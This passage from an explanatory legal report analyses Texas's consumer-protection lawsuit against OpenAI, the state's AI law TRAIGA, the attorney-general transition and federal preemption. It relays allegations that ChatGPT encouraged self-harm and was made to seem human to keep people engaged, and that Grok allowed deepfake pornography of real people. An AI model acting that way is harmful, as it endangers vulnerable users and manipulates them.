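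| If the company fixes the problem | The office cannot sue | The office can still sue |
| When the office can demand information | After a consumer complaint | When it believes that someone may have relevant material |
| Penalties | $10,000 to $12,000 per curable violation, $80,000 to $200,000 per incurable one, and $2,000 to $40,000 per day | Up to $10,000 per violation, with more available for deception aimed at taking money from people aged 65 or over |

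Intent is the biggest obstacle to a TRAIGA claim. Texas accuses OpenAI of the "careless introduction of ChatGPT", but carelessness does not show an intent to encourage suicide. The office would need something like an internal document showing that OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to encourage self-harm, or knew that a feature did so and kept it for that reason. Texas also alleges that OpenAI intentionally made ChatGPT seem human, but the alleged purpose was to keep people using it.

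The three cases would also be a poor basis for a TRAIGA suit. The Nelson death and the Florida shooting happened in 2025, before the law took effect, and the Tumbler Ridge shooting happened in Canada. OpenAI could invoke TRAIGA's defences for misuse by others and for violations a company finds through its own testing.

Intent can still matter under the DTPA. To prove that a company unlawfully failed to disclose information about a product, the state must show that the company knew the information and withheld it to induce a purchase or other transaction. If Texas relies on that provision for its failure-to-warn claim, it will need evidence of what OpenAI knew. But it can also argue that OpenAI's statements about safety were misleading, regardless of what the company intended.

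Bracewell and Syed (2026) report in *Texas AG Wields Consumer Protection Law Against Tech Cos* that the office believes it can sue over a deceptive practice even if no consumer relied on it or suffered harm. They warn that an old, obscure or subjective statement could become a violation, whether or not it reached a consumer. Both are defence lawyers who have represented Google, so they have reason to stress the dangers, and they are describing the state's position rather than settled law. If courts accept that position, Texas wouldn't have to prove that a false claim about ChatGPT caused anyone's death.

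The waiting period would also have mattered. To sue under TRAIGA on 23 October, the office would have had to send OpenAI a notice by 24 August. OpenAI could then have changed ChatGPT and argued that it had cured the violation. Under the DTPA, the office can sue even a company that stops the conduct as soon as the office contacts it.

A 2026 ruling made the DTPA even more useful for investigations. PFLAG, a national organisation for LGBTQ people and their families, had challenged DTPA demands from Paxton's office for records connected with gender-affirming medical care for minors. The Texas Supreme Court upheld the office's authority to issue such demands, and Kelley Drye's *AG Watch* (2026) says the decision strengthens that authority.

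The case also shows how widely the office can look for evidence, since PFLAG is an advocacy group rather than a clinic. In an AI case, the office could send demands to a developer's business customers or outside safety testers before any consumer complained about the developer. TRAIGA's complaint requirement, by contrast, could give a company grounds to challenge a demand.

The DTPA's one apparent disadvantage is its lower maximum penalty per violation, but the total depends on how the court counts violations. If a court treated the deployment of ChatGPT as a single incurable TRAIGA violation that continued for the 296 days from 1 January to 23 October 2026, the penalty would be between $672,000 and about $12 million. About 1,200 DTPA violations at $10,000 each would reach the same maximum. The DTPA penalty could be far larger if each misled Texan counted as a separate violation, although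 a court might instead count each misleading statement once.

### Why the office may have left TRAIGA out

News reports of the lawsuit give no official explanation for the choice of laws, but the intent requirement is probably the main reason. Months before the lawsuit, Driscoll wrote that the DTPA has a lower threshold of proof and that the office "doesn't need TRAIGA" to pursue AI companies.

The 60-day wait probably mattered less. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman over similar conduct on 1 June 2026, as the Washington Examiner reported in *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices* (2026). If Texas had sent a TRAIGA notice the next day, it could have sued from the start of August, but it waited until late October.

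Texas also seems to have borrowed from Florida's complaint. Both states attribute OpenAI's rise to "a web of deceit and the exploitation of users". Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Sued by Florida AG Over Alleged Exploitation of ChatGPT Users* quotes Florida's version, which includes the phrase "(including Floridians)". Texas's later version has "(including Texans)" instead. The passage about mass shooters and vulnerable people is also nearly identical. Florida sued under its own deceptive practices law, so a Texas lawyer adapting the complaint would naturally use the DTPA. Adding TRAIGA would have required a new theory about intent.

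Habit may also have played a part. Paxton's suit against Snap, the owner of Snapchat, was also filed in Collin County under the DTPA and the SCOPE Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *Snap Hit With Texas AG Suit Over Addictiveness, Teen Safety*. The Texas Lawbook's *Texas Emerges as a Leading Force in State Privacy Law Enforcement* describes the same approach in privacy cases, where calling certain violations "deceptive acts" gave Paxton more ways to investigate and punish companies.

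The office can still add a TRAIGA claim later. If it sent OpenAI a notice on the day it filed the lawsuit, the 60-day cure period would end on 22 December 2026. Documents OpenAI has to produce in the current case could also provide the evidence of intent the office would need.

### Motives and methods

Paxton filed the lawsuit 11 days before the November election, when he was the Republican candidate in a close US Senate race that he went on to lose. Klibanoff (2026), in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*, pointed out that Elon Musk was funding the campaign and that Musk's AI product, Grok, competes with ChatGPT. The injunction would apply only to OpenAI, so if a judge kept Texan minors off ChatGPT and held up new OpenAI models for review, Grok could take the business.

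Paxton's defenders can point out that nine other states sued OpenAI over similar allegations before Texas did. Florida sued first, and eight more states followed on 14 October. Bot Mutiny lists them as Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho and Montana. Most have Republican attorneys general, but Arizona's is a Democrat. Given these earlier suits, it's hard to argue that the Texas case exists only because of Musk. The timing is still open to criticism, since Texas had almost five months to sue after Florida's filing and did so with early voting under way.

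Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company, drew criticism for letting users make deepfake pornography from photos of real people, including children. California's attorney general opened an investigation, but Texas had taken no action against Musk when Klibanoff reported on the OpenAI lawsuit. Paxton's office may not have used TRAIGA's ban on illegal deepfakes because of its "sole intent" requirement, but a similar problem with intent didn't stop the office from suing OpenAI under other laws. It could still have investigated whether Musk's company had misled Texans about Grok's safeguards. It may be doing so privately, although it announced its investigations of Character.AI, Meta and DeepSeek.

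Critics also object to who is running the case. The state's outside lawyers include Ashley Keller, who often works for Paxton's office, and Tony Buzbee, who defended Paxton in the 2023 impeachment trial. Hiring Paxton's own defence lawyer for state work invites suspicion of favouritism. But outside firms also helped win the Meta settlement, and HB 149 provided no money for enforcement. News reports don't give the fee terms for the OpenAI case. If the lawyers get a share of the money recovered, they could have an incentive to accept a large payment in exchange for weaker safety terms.

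The choice of county has drawn attention too. Collin County is Paxton's political home. George and Newman trace the earlier Meta suit to Harrison County and suits against Google to Midland and Victoria counties. The office sued the gaming platform Roblox in King County, which had 265 residents at the 2020 census. The DTPA allows the state to sue in any county where the defendant has done business, so the office has a wide choice when a company has customers all over Texas. That choice can affect which judge and jurors hear the case, but not who hears an appeal. Since September 2024, the Fifteenth Court of Appeals has heard appeals in most civil cases brought by the state. A defendant can ask to move a case if the office picked a county that the law doesn't allow, but not merely because the state expects a friendlier judge there.

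Courts have sometimes stopped DTPA cases altogether, as when an appeals court dismissed the Victoria County suit against Google for lack of jurisdiction. OpenAI and Altman are based in California and could try a similar defence. Texas can answer that OpenAI offers ChatGPT to Texans and that Nelson was one of them. Altman may have a better chance than OpenAI of getting the case against him dismissed, because Texas would have to show that its claims arise from his own dealings with the state as well as the company's.

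Moving the dispute to federal court looks less promising. In September 2026 a federal judge sent Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). That ruling doesn't bind a judge in Texas, but the two complaints are so alike that OpenAI would need to explain why the result should differ.

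## What happens to enforcement after Paxton, and can federal policy stop it?

Ken Paxton has only a few weeks left as attorney general. On 3 November 2026 he lost the US Senate race to James Talarico. *Talarico flips Texas Senate seat in historic Democratic breakthrough* (Cobler, 2026) describes Talarico as the first Democrat Texas has elected to the US Senate since 1988. The same night Nathan Johnson, a Democratic state senator from Dallas, beat the Republican Mayes Middleton in the race for attorney general. *Nathan Johnson wins Texas attorney general's office in big upset* (Klibanoff, 2026) reports that Johnson will be the first Democrat to lead the office in almost 30 years. State law requires him to take over when the new term begins on 1 January 2027, or as soon as possible afterwards.

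### The handover

TRAIGA gives its powers to whoever is attorney general, and the office sues in the name of the State of Texas. The OpenAI case will therefore continue under Johnson unless someone ends it, and companies that have received civil investigative demands will still have to answer them. Old settlements also remain in force. Pieces Technologies must keep its promises about accuracy claims until 2029, unless Johnson's office agrees to release it early.

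Paxton has probably run out of time to bring a first TRAIGA lawsuit. He must wait 60 days after a notice before suing, so he could sue before the end of December only if his office sent the notice by 1 November. Johnson would decide whether to sue over any later notice.

Paxton can still settle or drop existing cases, and his office has dropped almost two dozen since the election, according to The Gilmer Mirror's *Attorney General-elect Nathan Johnson says he'll scrutinize Paxton's tenure* (2026), which reprints a Texas Tribune interview. They include suits against nonprofits and against out-of-state doctors accused of mailing abortion pills into Texas. Johnson called them "political stunts" and said Paxton's office was dropping them to avoid the spectacle of a new attorney general throwing them out. That motive would apply less to the OpenAI case, because nine other states have brought similar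 suits and Johnson wants to do more consumer protection work of this kind.

### Johnson's plans for AI

In August 2026 Johnson proposed an "AI audit" of Texas law. He would review the state's consumer protection, competition and employment laws and send the legislature a list of recommended changes within 30 days of taking office, according to Axios' *Texas AG candidate unveils "AI audit" plan* (2026). He said laws that seemed adequate three years ago "might as well have been 3,000 years ago". Defender Network reports that he also plans to look for gaps in consumer law on AI-driven scams and data privacy.

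His example of a gap was that Texas doesn't make employers disclose when they use AI to decide whom to fire. HB 1709 would have regulated AI used in such decisions, but Johnson voted for the weaker HB 149. So did Middleton and every other senator, as the Texas Senate's *Senate Journal* (2025) shows. The bill's Senate sponsor, Charles Schwertner, offered all three floor amendments, and none changed the intent requirements.

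TRAIGA has another weakness for workers. The Texas Legislature defined a "consumer" as a resident acting in an individual or household context, and excluded anyone acting in an employment context. The attorney general's office can issue a TRAIGA demand after receiving a complaint through its complaint page, which is for consumers. An employer accused of using a discriminatory firing tool could therefore argue that a complaint from the worker it fired doesn't authorize a demand. A court might well reject that argument, since the section on demands refers only to "a complaint", but the legislature could settle the question by changing the definition.

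Johnson also told Axios that he would enforce the law less selectively than Paxton, who he said "leaves alone anyone affiliated with Elon Musk". Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company, is an obvious test of that promise, and Johnson could investigate it under the DTPA without a new law.

Technology companies have little reason to expect weaker enforcement after Paxton. He brought at least two dozen lawsuits against large tech companies in five years, according to The Texas Tribune (2026), a record that fits poorly with Johnson's charge that he neglected consumer protection and antitrust work. Matthew Ferraro, a partner at Crowell & Moring, told the newspaper that regulators of both parties are interested in these companies and that political changes probably wouldn't reduce scrutiny of them.

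Dan Morales, the last Democrat to serve as Texas attorney general, was also tough on big companies. In the 1990s he won a $17 billion settlement from the tobacco industry. The Gilmer Mirror's *Texas Republicans built the attorney general's office into a conservative machine* (2026) calls it the largest single-state settlement in US history. It was about twelve times the size of the Meta settlement, for which Paxton's office has claimed a similar record.

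### What Johnson can change alone

*Paxton dropping suits as he prepares to leave office* (Klibanoff, Runnels and colleagues, 2026) reports that Johnson intends to review all of Paxton's lawsuits and has signalled that he won't continue some of the more controversial ones. Brandon Rottinghaus, a political scientist at the University of Houston, said an attorney general has "enormous discretion" over which cases to pursue and which laws to enforce aggressively (Rahman, 2026, *How Texas is already breaking from Ken Paxton's conservative agenda*).

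In the OpenAI case, that discretion is almost complete. Texas procedure lets a plaintiff drop its own claims at almost any point before it finishes presenting its evidence, so Johnson could end the case without persuading the judge that it was weak. He could also keep the deception claims but drop the riskiest demand, which is for a court-approved evaluator of new models. Or he could negotiate alongside the other nine states. OpenAI would probably prefer one set of terms to ten, and the states would have more leverage together.

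The next attorney general would also inherit the outside lawyers Paxton chose for the case. Paxton has defended hiring private firms by saying the office lacks the staff to take on massive corporations, ProPublica reported. The office had no competitive-bid documents for its contingent-fee contracts, under which the lawyers' pay depends on the outcome, and said state law exempted it from seeking bids. Johnson has promised to look at how Paxton ran the office, and these contracts would be a natural place to start. But replacing the lawyers in the middle of a large case could delay it, and the office would still need people with the expertise to run it.

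Johnson could make TRAIGA more visible by having the office publish how many complaints it has received and how many violation notices it has sent, which nothing in the Act prevents. Those numbers would show whether the office has been enforcing the law quietly or hardly at all.

### The 2027 session

The intent requirements, the cure period, the penalties and the rule that a complaint must come first are all in the statute, so only the legislature can change them. It next meets on 12 January 2027 and must finish by 31 May unless the governor calls a special session. In June 2026 Driscoll wrote that lawyers would still be working under the same statute two years later. That forecast now looks less likely to hold, because Democrats also won the offices of governor and lieutenant governor, according to The Texas Tribune's *Nathan Johnson*. Law360's *Attys Consider Corporate Implications Of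 Blue Texas* says the new governor and attorney general have both pledged more regulation of industry.

The lieutenant governor presides over the Senate and strongly influences which bills reach a vote, but any change needs a majority in both chambers. Members have been able to file bills since 9 November, and the deadline for most bills is 12 March. Early filings are a poor guide to what lawmakers will take up, since Capriglione filed HB 149 on the last day allowed in 2025. If Johnson keeps to his schedule, his recommendations will arrive around the end of January, in time to be turned into bills.

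Even if the legislature changed the law quickly, the change couldn't take effect until about the end of August unless two-thirds of each chamber voted for an earlier date. The state constitution also forbids retroactive laws, so a lower standard of intent wouldn't help Texas punish something a company did in 2026.

Funding may affect enforcement as much as the law's wording does. HB 149 came with no funding for the extra staff and outside experts the attorney general's office said it would need. The clause the Texas Senate added to excuse agencies from unfunded duties also requires an agency that skips a duty for this reason to say so in its next budget request and estimate the cost of carrying it out. If legislators wanted more TRAIGA enforcement, they could fund it in the 2027 budget without changing the bans.

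### The federal order

Congress was already considering limits on state AI laws when Texas passed TRAIGA. Governor Greg Abbott noted in his signing message that a federal budget bill would stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, and that states that enforced them anyway would risk losing federal money. If the bill became law, he wrote, state agencies should do what was necessary to protect the funding. Nine days later, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

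President Trump then tried a different route, signing an executive order in December 2025 called *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also directed the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws and withhold some broadband funding from states that have them.

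Driscoll argues that TRAIGA is in a better position than laws like Colorado's because it bans harmful conduct without requiring companies to build or test their systems in a particular way. He describes the task force as a response to laws that require bias testing or force companies to alter truthful outputs. For example, if a landlord's screening tool accurately predicts that one group of applicants will miss rent more often, a law against unequal outcomes might push the landlord to adjust those predictions. Under TRAIGA, the landlord can leave the predictions unchanged unless he chose the tool in order to discriminate illegally.

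The order is broader than Driscoll's description. The task force can challenge any state AI law that conflicts with the administration's policy of a "minimally burdensome" national framework. The concerns about truthful outputs and about forced disclosures that violate the First Amendment appear in the instructions to the Commerce Department. TRAIGA isn't exempt from the order, but the task force has little in it to attack. Its discrimination ban requires intent. Its disclosure duty covers only government agencies and health-care providers, and a clinic's notice to a patient that it uses AI is short and factual. The most exposed part may be the ban on systems that encourage self-harm or crime, because a company could argue that the state is punishing speech, but that ban also requires intent, which helps Texas.

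The Justice Department would also need a legal basis for its challenge, because an executive order can't cancel a state law. It could argue that TRAIGA conflicts with an existing federal law or places an unconstitutional burden on interstate commerce. The second argument became harder to win in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California pork law in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*. That law applied the same rule to pork from every state, just as TRAIGA applies the same rules to Texas and out-of-state companies.

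In June Driscoll thought it plausible that the task force would defeat Colorado's law while TRAIGA survived. That outcome would support his argument less than it seems to, because the government has good reason to pick the easiest target first, and TRAIGA could survive because nobody challenged it. TRAIGA could also become a better target if the legislature adopted Johnson's idea of making employers disclose their use of AI, which is the sort of compelled disclosure that the order singles out. Bringing back HB 1709's impact assessments would go further. Such laws might well survive in court, but Texas would have to defend them.

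An act of Congress would be a much greater threat, because federal law overrides conflicting state law. Its effect on Texas would depend on what it exempted. Ten states had sued OpenAI by late October 2026, and no such act had stopped them.

### Could federal policy stop the OpenAI lawsuit?

The DTPA is safer than TRAIGA in one way, because it isn't an AI law. Texas can sue a chatbot company for lying about safety just as it can sue a car dealer, and a deception claim doesn't require anyone to alter a truthful output. The House version of the 2025 moratorium exempted general laws that treat AI the same way as comparable products, so ordinary deception cases might have survived even that.

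The order Texas wants from the judge is different because it would require a court-appointed expert to approve each new OpenAI model. Car dealers face no such requirement, and it would work much like a state licensing system for AI. Joanna Forster, a Crowell & Moring partner who represents tech companies, told the Tribune that companies facing different state rules can run different versions of a product, leave some states, or follow the strictest state's rules everywhere. If OpenAI chose the last option, a Collin County judge would in effect control when the whole country got a new model. The executive order aims to prevent that kind of result, and federal law allows the Justice Department to make that argument in state court.

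The reasoning that protects TRAIGA protects the lawsuit's claims much better than it protects the advance-approval remedy. Even without federal help, OpenAI could argue that requiring advance approval restricts speech before anyone has shown it to be harmful. The parts of the case about children are stronger. The executive order directed officials to draft a national law that would override state AI rules but leave state child-safety protections in place. That exception applies only to the proposed law and doesn't bind the task force.

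### Paxton's promises and the office's conduct

During the Senate campaign Paxton presented himself as an opponent of Big Tech who would protect children. On 24 August 2026 he released a platform on data centres, the buildings full of servers that run AI systems. *Ken Paxton releases data center platform* (Habashy, 2026) says in its headline that he promised to ban chatbots that endanger children, but its text describes criminal liability for companies whose data centres power such chatbots. He also promised to keep Chinese technology out of US data centres, and he backed a bill to let data centres build their own off-grid power systems exempt from federal regulation.

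Much of this matches what Paxton's office did. It investigated Character.AI over children's safety and DeepSeek over privacy and security, and it is asking a judge to keep Texan minors off ChatGPT. The office's AI cases have all been civil, but that is weak evidence of how sincere he is, because a Texas attorney general generally can't prosecute a crime unless a local prosecutor asks for help.

The choice of defendants is harder to reconcile with the campaign platform. The office has pursued companies that make chatbots or run platforms, while the campaign promise would also cover a company that only rents out servers. TRAIGA, by contrast, protects a developer when someone else misuses its system. The promise would presumably cover Grok too, yet Texas had taken no action against Musk two months later, when Klibanoff reported on the OpenAI lawsuit.

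Paxton's platform fits fairly well with Trump's approach of regulating the industry lightly except on child safety. His lawsuit fits less well, because its demand for an approved evaluator covers models for adults as well as children and would give a Texas court more control over AI releases than anything in Johnson's published plans.
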